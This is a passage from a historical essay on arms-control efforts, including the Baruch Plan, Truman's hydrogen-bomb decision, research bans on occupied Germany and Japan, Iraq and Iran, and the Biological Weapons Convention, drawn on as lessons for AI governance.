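Moscow objected mainly to the order of the steps. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would have disclosed nothing comparable at that point. It would have handed over its plants in stages and its bombs at the end, and the plan set no date for it to stop making bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because Washington could have abandoned the process halfway, after learning what the Soviet Union had, while still holding its own bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same complaint at the time. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking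 to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a plan that reversed the order of Baruch's. All countries would promise not to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Since only the United States had any, it would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, historians believe that Moscow never expected Washington to accept this.

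Baruch spent much of the negotiation on the veto, which mattered less. Acheson and other critics pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the other countries could respond only by threatening war, and a Security Council veto would not prevent that. By then Baruch had told the American public so often that removing the veto was essential that he had little room to drop the demand. In December the United Nations commission approved his plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a refusal.

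Neither country paused its weapons work during the talks. The American stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949.

### Would a fairer offer have worked?

According to Hatz's summary of *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (2025), Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. They contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading further. On this view, a rival will not accept a proposal that locks in the other side's lead.

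Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the order of steps was a serious obstacle, but they call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that removing any one of its causes would not have saved the plan. Inspection was perhaps the hardest problem to solve. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown American bombers where to strike, and several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured a preventive attack in those years. American officials also felt little urgency. Many expected their monopoly to last for years because they thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the industry to use it.

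Stalin had committed to building a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe think only very different circumstances could have produced an agreement, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or a rough balance of military power between the countries.

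Gromyko's plan supports this second explanation. If Moscow had objected only to the order of steps, it could have asked for a more even order and still accepted serious checks. Instead it proposed that each state punish its own offenders, and kept a veto over everything else. Zaidi and Dafoe warn, however, that historians know much less about Soviet policy than about American policy. Also, nobody ever offered Stalin a plan under which both sides gave up something at each step. The Baruch Plan shows that it is hard for a country with a monopoly and a country racing to end it to strike a bargain, but it is weaker evidence about two countries that both lack the weapon.

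### The weapon that neither side had

A hydrogen bomb, which physicists then called the Super, fuses light nuclei, such as those of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, instead of splitting heavy ones. Only an atomic bomb can produce enough heat to start the fusion, but adding more fuel to the design makes the explosion bigger, with no obvious limit. American physicists expected the Super to be about a thousand times as powerful as the bombs of 1945.

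Scientists had been thinking about the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", since 1942, and many of them had changed their minds about it. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) traces these shifts. Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi endorsed the Super during the war, opposed it on moral grounds in late 1945 and supported work on it again by 1947. Only Edward Teller backed it consistently. He told Fermi in October 1945 that if such a bomb was possible, scientists could do no more than delay it by some years.

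The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, made the question urgent. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, urged his colleagues to consider an effort as large as the one that had produced the atomic bomb. The commission asked for advice from its General Advisory Committee, a group of leading scientists chaired by Oppenheimer. Eight of the committee's nine members met on 29 and 30 October.

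The physicist Herbert York, who had directed America's second weapons laboratory, published long extracts from their report in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). The advisers supported other work on nuclear weapons. They recommended producing more fissile material, developing more bombs for the battlefield and testing the "booster", an atomic bomb that uses a little fusion fuel to explode more efficiently. They thought the Super had a better than even chance of success within five years, but all eight hoped that the world could avoid it, and none wanted an all-out effort to build it.

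They disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unconditional commitment never to build the weapon, which they feared could become an instrument of genocide. They hoped the American example would help limit war. They argued that American work on the Super would not deter the Soviet Union from building one, and that the United States could respond to an attack with its existing stock of atomic bombs.

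Fermi and Isidor Rabi instead wanted the President to say publicly that developing the Super would be wrong, and at the same time to invite other nations to pledge not to develop or build such weapons. They called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". According to Galison and Bernstein, Fermi had reluctantly concluded that America would have to build it if the Soviet Union did.

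Fermi and Rabi thought the pledge could work without inspectors. The committee had found that only a full test could show whether a design worked, and that a country might need many tests before it had a usable bomb. Other countries could detect these tests from a distance. American aircraft had just picked up debris from the first Soviet atomic test, which was far smaller than a successful Super would be. The pledge covered all development but could be checked only when a country tested. Fermi and Rabi argued that the United States would probably learn of any breach at that point, and that it had enough atomic bombs to retaliate.

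### Seven minutes in January

The five commissioners split three to two against a crash programme, with Lilienthal, now their chairman, in the majority. Truman then sought advice from Lilienthal, Acheson, by then secretary of state, and Louis Johnson, the secretary of defence. Lilienthal and Johnson disagreed so fiercely that the three met only twice.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent President Truman their own paper, arguing that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have the hydrogen bomb and that American restraint would not stop anyone else from building it. He had accepted their argument by 19 January 1950. When his three advisers met him for seven minutes on 31 January, he asked whether the Russians could do it. They nodded, and he replied that in that case "we have no choice". He announced his decision to go ahead with the bomb that day, and in March he secretly ordered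 an all-out effort.

McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, returned to this decision in The New York Review of Books (1982). He thought Truman had chosen correctly between building the weapon and giving it up alone, but he complained that nobody had shown the President a third option. The United States could have proposed that neither country set off a fusion explosion large enough to send debris into the international atmosphere. Bundy thought this thermonuclear test ban was a small step from what Fermi and Rabi had written. It would have allowed theoretical work and would not have required inspectors on Soviet territory, whom Stalin was never going to admit. But it could have prevented hydrogen bombs only if it took effect before anyone had tested one.

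Several things kept the idea from Truman. Officials kept the debate itself secret, so there was no public discussion, and even George Kennan, the State Department's chief planner, did not know how many atomic bombs his country had. The advisers obeyed the rules and did not lobby, while the Super's supporters lobbied hard. Nobody seems to have asked Fermi or Rabi to explain their proposal further. Bundy also thought Oppenheimer was so disgusted by the campaign for the Super that he stopped looking for a compromise and opposed the weapon outright. Less than ten days before the committee's report, Oppenheimer had written that exploring the weapon was unavoidable.

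The Baruch Plan, the American offer of 1946, made a more limited agreement harder to propose. Oppenheimer warned Kennan that any less binding proposal would cause too much argument inside the government to be ready in time. Officials could hardly suggest an uninspected ban without looking soft, because they had already demanded complete control and inspection. Yet such a ban would have required much less of Moscow and been easier to check.

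In early 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American science during the war, urged Acheson to seek an agreement before the first full test, but Acheson thought the programme had too much momentum to stop. On 1 November 1952 the United States exploded a device code-named Mike, with the force of ten million tons of TNT.

### What waiting would have cost

The Joint Chiefs assumed that it would be dangerous for the United States to hold back if the Soviet Union did not. York tested this assumption by working out what would have happened if the United States had given up the Super in 1950 while the Soviet Union carried on.

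How far the Soviet Union was behind the United States depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. Strauss later argued that America had acted just in time, because the first Soviet thermonuclear test followed Mike by less than a year. That test, on 12 August 1953, did involve fusion, but York pointed out that its force was only a few hundred thousand tons of TNT. The United States had already tested an ordinary atomic bomb of 500,000 tons, designed as a backup in case the Super failed. The Soviet Union did not explode a true superbomb, with a force of a few million tons, until 23 November 1955, three years after Mike.

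York then imagined two alternative histories. In both, the United States gives up the Super but continues theoretical studies and work on the booster and larger atomic bombs. The Soviet Union ignores the gesture and tests its partly fusion bomb in August 1953, as it did in reality. American scientists detect the test at once, and the government starts a crash programme.

| Event | What happened | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
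|---|---|---|---|
| American 500-kiloton atomic bomb | November 1952 | November 1952 or earlier | November 1952 or earlier |
| Soviet bomb using some fusion | August 1953 | August 1953 | August 1953 |
| First American superbomb | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First Soviet superbomb | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

The American dates are based on the real programme, which took nearly three years from Truman's decision to Mike. Adding the same interval to August 1953 gives April 1956. York thought the work would probably have gone faster if it had started in 1953, because the scientists would have had results from the booster test and much better computers. In the worst case, the United States would have tested its superbomb between two months before the Soviet Union and five months after it. A few months would have mattered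 little, since turning a first device into a large number of usable weapons usually takes years, and America had the greater capacity to produce them. In the meantime, its atomic bombs could have destroyed any Soviet city.

York considered a longer Soviet delay more likely because Soviet scientists had learned from Mike that a much better design existed, and its fallout may have given them clues about how it worked. Later evidence makes this less certain. By January 1954 both existing Soviet designs had reached a dead end. In Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, a biographer of Andrei Sakharov, the leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, thinks Sakharov then worked out the crucial design for himself that year. If so, he might have done it at much the same time without any American test, and York's worst case becomes more plausible. Others suspect espionage. Thomas Reed,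 an American weapons designer, believes a spy supplied a hint in 1954, though no document confirms it. If he is right, and the United States had held back, the spy would have had no hint to pass on.

Bundy found York's argument persuasive technically, because it holds even in York's worst case, but not politically. A president who had renounced the hydrogen bomb and then had to announce that the Soviet Union seemed to have one would have suffered enormous political damage, whatever the experts said about production rates.

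In York's scenario, the United States can catch up quickly partly because it stops so little work. It gives up a crash programme for the Super, but its theorists keep calculating and its engineers keep testing small fusion reactions. A true research ban would have stopped that work too, and the country would have needed longer to catch up if the Soviet Union had not complied. In this case, permitting research would have made it safer to give up the weapon.

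### What Moscow would have believed

Stolen information from American laboratories reached Moscow in 1945 and led to the first Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb, a small project under the physicist Yakov Zeldovich. In spring 1948 Klaus Fuchs, whose wartime spying had already helped the Soviet atomic bomb, supplied a much fuller account. According to Scientific American, his account seemed so elaborate that Soviet leaders took it as proof of an intensive American effort and ordered a second team of theorists to assist Zeldovich.

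Igor Tamm formed the new group that June and brought in several of his students, including the 27-year-old Sakharov. The American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design* notes that nobody yet knew whether a hydrogen bomb was possible and that few Soviet physicists were working on one. Within months Sakharov invented the layered design that the Soviet Union tested in August 1953.

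Soviet leaders strengthened their programme in response to an American effort that was largely imaginary, much as the Allies had once raced against Germany. American work on the Super had low priority in 1948 and had produced nothing practical, and Fuchs knew only about studies up to 1946. The episode is good evidence that fear of a rival can speed up weapons research. It also suggests that Moscow might have felt less pressure if it had known how little the Americans were doing.

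If Truman had renounced the Super in late 1949, as six of his advisers wished, the announcement alone would probably not have persuaded Moscow to stop. Soviet leaders thought they had secret evidence that American scientists were hard at work on the weapon. Sakharov wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Stalin and his police chief Beria already understood its potential and would not have given it up. He thought they would have seen an American halt as either a trick or a sign of stupidity or weakness, and would have pressed ahead in both cases.

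Sakharov had no reason to flatter Stalin, since by the time he wrote this he had spent years in internal exile for opposing the Soviet government. But in 1949 he was a junior theorist who was not among Stalin's advisers and had probably never seen Fuchs's report, so he was inferring what the leaders would have thought. He may also have wanted to believe that the bomb was inevitable. His friends Eisenhower and Sagdeev, who reviewed the memoirs in *Sakharov in His Own Words*, found no repentance in them and noted that he felt closer to Teller than to Oppenheimer. Still, his judgment fits what else historians know. Bundy found no sign of Soviet hesitation and pointed out that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant had ever given a solid reason to expect Stalin to follow an American example.

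Sakharov's testimony is therefore a strong argument against the six advisers who wanted America to stop alone, but a much weaker one against Fermi and Rabi. If the Soviets had suspected a trick, they would have thought the Americans were secretly continuing. But under a test ban like Bundy's, the Americans could have continued their calculations openly, and they could hardly have hidden a ten-megaton explosion. If the Soviets had instead tried to exploit American stupidity by testing first, they would have gained a few months at most, based on York's dates. These are the conditions in which restraint is easiest in the two-state example.

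A test ban would still have had problems. The two governments would have had to distinguish a forbidden fusion test from a test of a boosted atomic bomb, which American scientists were already planning. Soviet scientists might also have been less able to detect small American tests than the Americans were to detect Soviet ones. And Sakharov's broader claim, that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin and Beria, applies to a mutual pledge too. If Stalin wanted the weapon whatever the Americans did, he would have refused to sign, or signed and secretly prepared for a test. Bundy did not claim that Stalin would have accepted a ban. But if Stalin had refused, the United States would have lost little, because Truman could have ordered the same programme a few months later.

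York thought the chance of a lasting agreement was much less than even and depended on delaying the weapon until Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev were in power, since both took arms control more seriously than their predecessors. Stalin died in March 1953, only four months after the test that Bush had wanted to forestall. His successors let the test of Sakharov's bomb go ahead that August. Ten years later Khrushchev accepted the ban on atmospheric tests, which did not require inspections, but by then both countries had hydrogen bombs.

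## What happened when research itself was forbidden?

In April 1946, two months before Baruch presented his plan, the four powers occupying Germany agreed on a law against dangerous research there, a restriction they never managed to accept for themselves. Their troops were already in the country, so they didn't need German consent or trust. Later bans on Iraq, Iran and biological weapons all lacked some advantage that the occupiers of Germany and Japan had.

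### Occupied Germany

The Control Council's *Control of Scientific Research* (1946), usually called Law No. 25, treated applied and fundamental research differently. Applied research meant putting scientific knowledge to industrial use, or taking laboratory results as far as a pilot plant. The law banned applied research outright on a list of subjects that began with applied nuclear physics and included rockets, jet engines and ships. It also banned fundamental research that was mainly military. Germans could do other fundamental research unless it needed installations whose size or special construction would make them valuable for applied military work.

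Under this last test, officers did not have to judge physicists' motives. Nobody can tell from a calculation about neutrons whether its author wants a power station or a bomb, but a large reactor is easy to see. The law therefore left most theory alone and restricted what physicists could build.

No laboratory could operate without permission from the commander of its zone. Every four months it had to report each problem it was studying, the possible uses, the source of the money and the person in charge. The Control Council wanted enough data for competent people to check the results. A laboratory that planned fundamental work on a listed subject had to give written notice first. Commanders could inspect laboratories, and they kept a register of research staff. Offenders faced prison, hard labour or, in serious cases, death. Senior scientists who had been active Nazis had to be dismissed,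 but past work on weapons was not in itself a reason to dismiss anyone.

The laboratories filed their reports, and the CIA's *Research Establishments* lists a complete set from the American zone for 1946 to 1948. It is unclear how well anyone understood them. Edelstein (1948), who had just resigned as the State Department's special adviser on reparations, complained in *Science as Reparations* that the American officials who approved projects knew little science, and that university and industrial scientists answered to two separate bureaucracies.

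When West Germany got its own government in 1949, the three Western powers kept control of nuclear work. According to *Fifty years of German nuclear legislation*, they banned reactors and the production of uranium and thorium metal without exception. The American Institute of Physics' *Reviving German Science* describes the ban as covering all research on fission. Other nuclear physics continued, and a commission under Werner Heisenberg coordinated it. In 1952 he led the German delegation that helped choose Geneva as the site of CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics.

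The victors were meanwhile competing for the scientists whose work they had restricted. Heisenberg said in early 1947 that the Soviet Union was offering German atomic experts 6,000 roubles a month, then about $500. Edelstein reported that scientists in the Soviet zone received money, equipment and encouragement whatever their politics. Those in the American zone, he said, lacked funds, and one leading institute had become an officers' club. He thought the United States had to choose between reviving German science, which risked another aggressive Germany, and letting scientists' skills go to waste in the west while the Soviet Union used those in the east.

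Some of these skills did reach the Soviet bomb programme. German and Austrian specialists working there helped develop a simple and efficient gas centrifuge, and one of them, the engineer Gernot Zippe, reproduced the design in the West after his release in 1956. The ban did not start this movement, because Soviet recruiters were at work in 1945, before the law existed, but it gave physicists who could not work at home one more reason to accept an offer from abroad.

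The research restrictions ended with the occupation of West Germany on 5 May 1955, according to Balcar's (2020) history of the Max Planck Society, the country's main organisation for basic research. The formal repeal came only in 1960, with a new atomic energy law. Heisenberg had spent years urging officials to prepare for the end of the ban. By October 1955 the government had a ministry for atomic affairs, and large reactor centres followed at Karlsruhe and Jülich. Within a decade West Germany was a leading exporter of nuclear technology, so ten years without fission research had not put it at a lasting disadvantage.

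The ban also failed to end West Germany's wish for nuclear arms. Konrad Adenauer's government tried to obtain warheads for its army in the later 1950s, and the United States supplied delivery vehicles but kept control of the warheads. By then other restraints had replaced the research ban. Adenauer had undertaken in 1952 to outlaw the development, production and possession of atomic weapons, according to a British minister's parliamentary answer in Hansard (1954). West Germany again renounced the manufacture of atomic weapons when it joined the Western alliance. The United States also tried to keep tight control of German nuclear work in the late 1950s, according to *The nuclear nation and the German question*. The ban's main achievement was probably to delay German nuclear work until the Western powers and Bonn had agreed on these arrangements.

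### Occupied Japan

The Americans destroyed research equipment in Japan before the Allies had settled the rules. A directive of September 1945 restricted research on separating uranium 235 in bulk. In October the physicist Yoshio Nishina asked to run one of his cyclotrons, machines that accelerate particles to study atomic nuclei, for work in biology, medicine, chemistry and metallurgy. According to Low (2006), in *Accelerators and politics in postwar Japan*, the occupation authorities agreed but withdrew permission after consulting Washington. On 24 November army engineers began dismantling Nishina's two cyclotrons in Tokyo and one each in Kyoto and Osaka. The physicist in charge at Kyoto protested in vain that his had no military use.

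Low traces the order to the office of General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project. Groves had asked a member of his staff to "secure" the cyclotrons, and somebody apparently took this to mean that the army should destroy them. Soldiers also mistook another machine in Osaka for a fifth cyclotron. The embarrassed occupation authorities sent for two physicists who could tell the machines apart. Both had spent the war working on radar, so they had no nuclear secrets to let slip to the Japanese.

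Routine supervision was lighter. The Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers' *SCAPIN-984* (1946) required each laboratory in occupied Japan to report twice a year on its work and list the projects it wanted to do next. Officials could follow up with a visit. In a memorandum attached to the order, staff admitted that there had been no clear policy on research and that the earlier monthly reports were of little value. The authorities also registered people who knew about atomic energy and kept them under surveillance.

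The Americans then tried to relax the ban. The State–War–Navy Coordinating Committee's *Appendix “B” of SWNCC 52/23 as Approved December 6* (1946) borrowed the German wording on fundamental research and would have let Japanese physicists produce minute quantities of fissile isotopes for study and teaching. Australia, China, New Zealand, the Philippines and the Soviet Union opposed this in the Far Eastern Commission, the Allied body that set occupation policy. On 30 January 1947 the commission unanimously adopted a replacement text, given in the Australian Embassy in Washington's *Embassy in Washington to Department of External Affairs* (1947), that prohibited all research on atomic energy, "of either a fundamental or applied nature". Several of the countries that insisted on the stricter rule had fought Japan on their own soil, and they were less willing than the distant United States to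 rely on a distinction between harmless and dangerous physics.

Fear of breaking the rule stopped more research than enforcement did. According to Low, Nishina's programme was the only one that the occupiers stopped by objecting to it, because other scientists avoided anything that might look like a violation. Many turned to theory. About thirty young researchers attended a weekly seminar in what was left of a Tokyo campus, led by Sin-itiro Tomonaga, who later shared a Nobel Prize. Experimental physics fell behind. From 1949 several leading physicists went to the United States, and one of them, Ryokichi Sagane, stayed for more than five years. The ban was only part of the reason. Japan was also poor, foreign journals were scarce, and nobody could send a letter abroad until May 1948.

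The secrecy rules that accompanied the ban also hindered medical research that had nothing to do with building weapons. Japanese doctors and scientists were studying the injuries of atomic bomb survivors, but the occupiers would not let them publish freely. According to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Documenting Hiroshima of 1945*, their collected reports did not appear until 1953.

Historians know of no secret bomb programme in either country under occupation. This was an easy success, because two ruined and occupied countries would have struggled to build a bomb even if research had been free. The more useful lesson is that the occupiers could control machines, workplaces and jobs, and where they did, they did not need to know what physicists were thinking.

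### Iraq after 1991

The United Nations attempted something similar in Iraq without occupying it. After a coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* cited reports that Iraq had tried to acquire material for a nuclear weapons programme in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It forbade Iraq to acquire or develop nuclear weapons, the material for them, or related research and development facilities. *UN Security Council resolutions 687, 707 and 715 and their implications* (Gsponer, Hurni and Klement, 1997) reports that the resolution also asked the IAEA to begin inspections immediately and to plan how to destroy or remove what inspectors found. A second resolution in August told Iraq to halt all nuclear activity except the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry. In October the Security Council approved plans for long-term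 monitoring (*Adopted by the Security Council at its 3012th meeting*).

Iraq at first denied having a weapons programme. In June 1991 its soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors photographing a convoy of trucks. The trucks carried parts of calutrons, large electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium. In September the inspectors found documents describing the bomb project, and Iraqi guards then held them in a Baghdad car park for four days. IAEA teams later demolished the main site for weapons design, and by early 1994 they had removed the last highly enriched uranium from the country.

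Even so, the inspectors learned of part of Iraq's nuclear work only after a defection. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Guessing what he would reveal, the Iraqi government handed over a large store of papers and admitted to a crash effort in 1990 to make one bomb from the fuel of its research reactors. Kamel also told inspectors that Iraq had since destroyed its banned weapons.

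In 1997 the IAEA reported no sign that Iraq could still physically produce a useful amount of bomb material. It added that no countrywide search could rule out easily concealed activities, such as calculations or small experiments. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and returned four years later. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, though the State Department's analysts dissented. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of this. The American-led invasion began less than two weeks later.

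The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, agreed with ElBaradei. Its 2004 report concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that nobody had made a concerted effort to restart it. The skills of Iraq's nuclear scientists had decayed since. The group also thought that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended. One centrifuge scientist had kept drawings and components buried in his garden since 1991. Captured officials had reasons to tell their captors what they wanted to hear, but the American government did not want to hear that the programme had ended in 1991, and the searches supported that conclusion.

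So the ban worked, but the countries that had imposed it went to war partly because they did not believe it had. Iraq bears much of the blame. In 1991 it secretly destroyed many chemical and biological weapons without inspectors present, and it could never fully account for them. The Survey Group believed that Saddam also preferred to keep Iran unsure whether he still had such weapons. But under a ban that covers research, a government has to prove that none of its scientists is working on the forbidden subject. Iraq could not have proved that even with good records, because the Security Council had no way to count ideas as it could count calutrons.

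Iraq had little to gain from trying harder, because American officials repeatedly said that sanctions would stay as long as Saddam ruled. In the two-state example, inspection encourages restraint because a state that refrains avoids the penalty. A state that expects the penalty either way has no such reason to refrain or to help inspectors confirm its restraint.

### The agreement with Iran

In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on research in return for relief from sanctions, under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. That December the IAEA reported that Iran had run a coordinated effort to study nuclear explosives until the end of 2003. Some work had continued after that, including computer modelling of a nuclear device between 2005 and 2009, but it had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies.

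In Section T of the agreement, Iran promised not to design, acquire or use computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices. This is one of the few bans on a specific kind of calculation that any government has accepted. Iran also promised not to develop explosively driven neutron sources, which can start the chain reaction in a bomb. It could work on certain detonation systems and high-speed cameras only for non-nuclear purposes, with the other parties' approval and under monitoring. Section T had no end date, whereas most of the agreement's limits on enrichment expired after ten or fifteen years.

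The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited the pace of centrifuge research instead of forbidding it. For ten years, Iran could test only four advanced models with uranium, in small numbers and without accumulating enriched uranium. The other governments wanted to delay when Iran could install faster machines. Iran also agreed to do no research for fifteen years on uranium metal, the form used in a bomb's core.

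Inspectors could check some of these promises much more thoroughly than others. They had cameras, seals and daily access at the enrichment plants, but Iran did not have to declare the equipment or sites relevant to Section T. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, said in 2017 that his agency's tools for verifying this section were limited, while Russia argued that verifying it was outside the agency's mandate. The IAEA reported no violation of Section T, but that is much weaker evidence of compliance than a lack of reported violations at an enrichment plant would be.

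According to the inspectors' figures, most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, and bombs usually need about 90 per cent.

| IAEA report | Highest enrichment level | Stock of enriched uranium |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013, before any limits | 20% | about 5,000 kg, counting only uranium in gas form |
| May 2018, as the United States withdrew | 3.67% | 124 kg |
| February 2021 | 20% | 2,968 kg |
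| June 2025, on the eve of the Israeli strikes | 60% | 9,875 kg, including 441 kg at 60% |

Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed in 2013. Under the agreement, it enriched uranium with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type. It twice slightly exceeded a limit on heavy water, but otherwise the IAEA's reports showed it keeping to the main nuclear limits. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran stayed within the enrichment limits for another year, then broke them in stages. In 2021 it also began producing uranium metal. An American defence official told Congress in 2023 that in 2018 Iran would have needed about twelve months to make enough material for one bomb, and that it now needed about twelve days.

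The sequence suggests that the agreement restrained Iran until the withdrawal. The withdrawal was not the only influence. An assassination and an act of sabotage, both of which Iran blamed on Israel, came shortly before two of its largest steps beyond the limits. Some limits would also have expired by now anyway, as the agreement's critics pointed out. Still, Iran had accepted the limits in exchange for sanctions relief and abandoned them after losing most of that relief.

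In December 2015 Iran shipped about eleven tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. Under a future agreement it could also ship out the uranium it has enriched since, but its engineers would keep what they learned by running advanced centrifuges after 2019, so a limit on research is harder to restore than a limit on material. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and inspectors lost track of the enriched uranium. In September the European parties brought back the United Nations sanctions, and in October Iran declared the 2015 agreement over.

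As far as American intelligence could tell in March 2025, Iran had not decided to build a bomb. But the end of the limits had raised its nuclear latency, meaning its ability to build one if it chose to, well above the level before 2015.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, forbids developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological weapons. People often call it a research ban, but the final text dropped a provision in a 1969 British draft that would have outlawed research aimed at making such weapons. Members may keep dangerous microbes in types and amounts they can justify for protective or other peaceful purposes. The convention had no inspectors, but a government that suspects another of violating it can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

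The Soviet Union was one of the three official sponsors of the Biological Weapons Convention, but around the time it signed, it began the largest expansion of biological weapons research in history. A secret decree in the early 1970s led to Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business. Tens of thousands of people worked there and at military sites on anthrax, plague, smallpox and the Marburg virus, and some of them tried to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths the government blamed on tainted meat.

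The Soviet army had studied biological weapons since the 1920s, so the treaty did not create this programme. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas trace its expansion largely to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a molecular biologist and vice-president of the Academy of Sciences. He persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering would transform these weapons and that Soviet biology had fallen dangerously behind, an argument he could have made with or without a treaty. Soviet biologists had suffered for decades under Trofim Lysenko, whose followers suppressed genetics with Stalin's support, and military money offered a way to rebuild their field.

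The ban affected how the work was done. Biopreparat made real vaccines and medicines as cover for its illegal research, and most outsiders could not tell the two apart. Secrecy also lasted longer than it otherwise might have, because admitting to the programme would have meant admitting to a breach. Western governments had suspicions, especially after Sverdlovsk, but did not grasp the scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin publicly acknowledged the programme in 1992.

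The ban may also have provoked the Soviet weapons program. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, and the United States dismantled its arsenal, but many Soviet officials did not believe it. Ken Alibek, who became deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues thought the American renunciation was a trick. In December 1991 he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and found disused buildings and peaceful laboratories. He emigrated to the United States the following year.

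American intelligence had encouraged the Soviet mistake. According to Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, the FBI used double agents around 1970 to pass Moscow false reports of a secret American biological programme. Presumably the aim was to make the Soviet Union waste money. If Soviet leaders believed the reports, they signed a treaty thinking that the United States was already cheating. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept small amounts of shellfish toxin against Nixon's orders, which is unlikely to have reassured Soviet leaders.

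The main Russian military archives are still closed, so it is hard to say how much this mattered. Alibek joined the programme after the decision to expand it, and people who made illegal weapons have a reason to say they thought everyone else was making them too. The best guess is that scientific ambition and military interest started the expansion, suspicion of the Americans made it easier to justify, and the treaty hid it without stopping it. If the United States did provoke Moscow, it was probably more through the false reports than through the ban.

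*Our WMD treaties are working* nevertheless counts the convention among agreements that have curbed the spread and use of terrible weapons. No government now admits to having biological weapons, and the treaty may have helped make them shameful. But most members had never wanted them, so a selection effect could explain much of this record. Of all the members, the Soviet Union most needed to change its behaviour, and the treaty provided no way to check whether it had.

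Kamel and Pasechnik each revealed work that inspectors or spies had not fully uncovered. When research leaves few physical traces, the people who do it are often the best source. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore relies on interviews and whistleblowers to police the research limits in its draft treaty on AI. But defectors may come late, as Pasechnik did, fourteen years after the convention took effect.

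### When biologists stopped themselves

While Biopreparat was getting under way, Western biologists were pausing some of the research it hoped to exploit. In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genes from different organisms. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert genes from animal viruses, including tumour-causing ones.

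The pause had no inspectors or legal penalties, yet scientists in the open research world appear to have kept it. It was short and narrow, few laboratories could then do the work, and there was a plan for ending it. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety rules that grew stricter with the estimated risk. A biologist could wait those months without giving up a career. The pause did nothing to slow the Soviet weapons scientists, but the scientists who proposed it were worried about accidents and had not designed it to restrain a hostile government.

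In the second case, researchers paused their work after they had already produced the worrying results. By late 2011 teams in Rotterdam and Wisconsin had altered H5N1, a bird flu that often kills the people it infects, so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. In January 2012, after a public outcry, 39 flu researchers announced that they would stop such experiments for sixty days. They extended the pause to about a year while governments wrote new rules, then resumed work in countries that had approved it. From 2014 to 2017 the American government withheld new funding from similar experiments, but this could not stop laboratories that had other sources of money.

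The flu researchers paused further experiments but did not withhold their findings. An American advisory board first asked both teams to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work, then dropped that request after seeing revised versions of the papers. Journals published both papers, including the methods, in mid-2012, halfway through the pause.

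## Why did South Africa and three former Soviet republics give up nuclear weapons?

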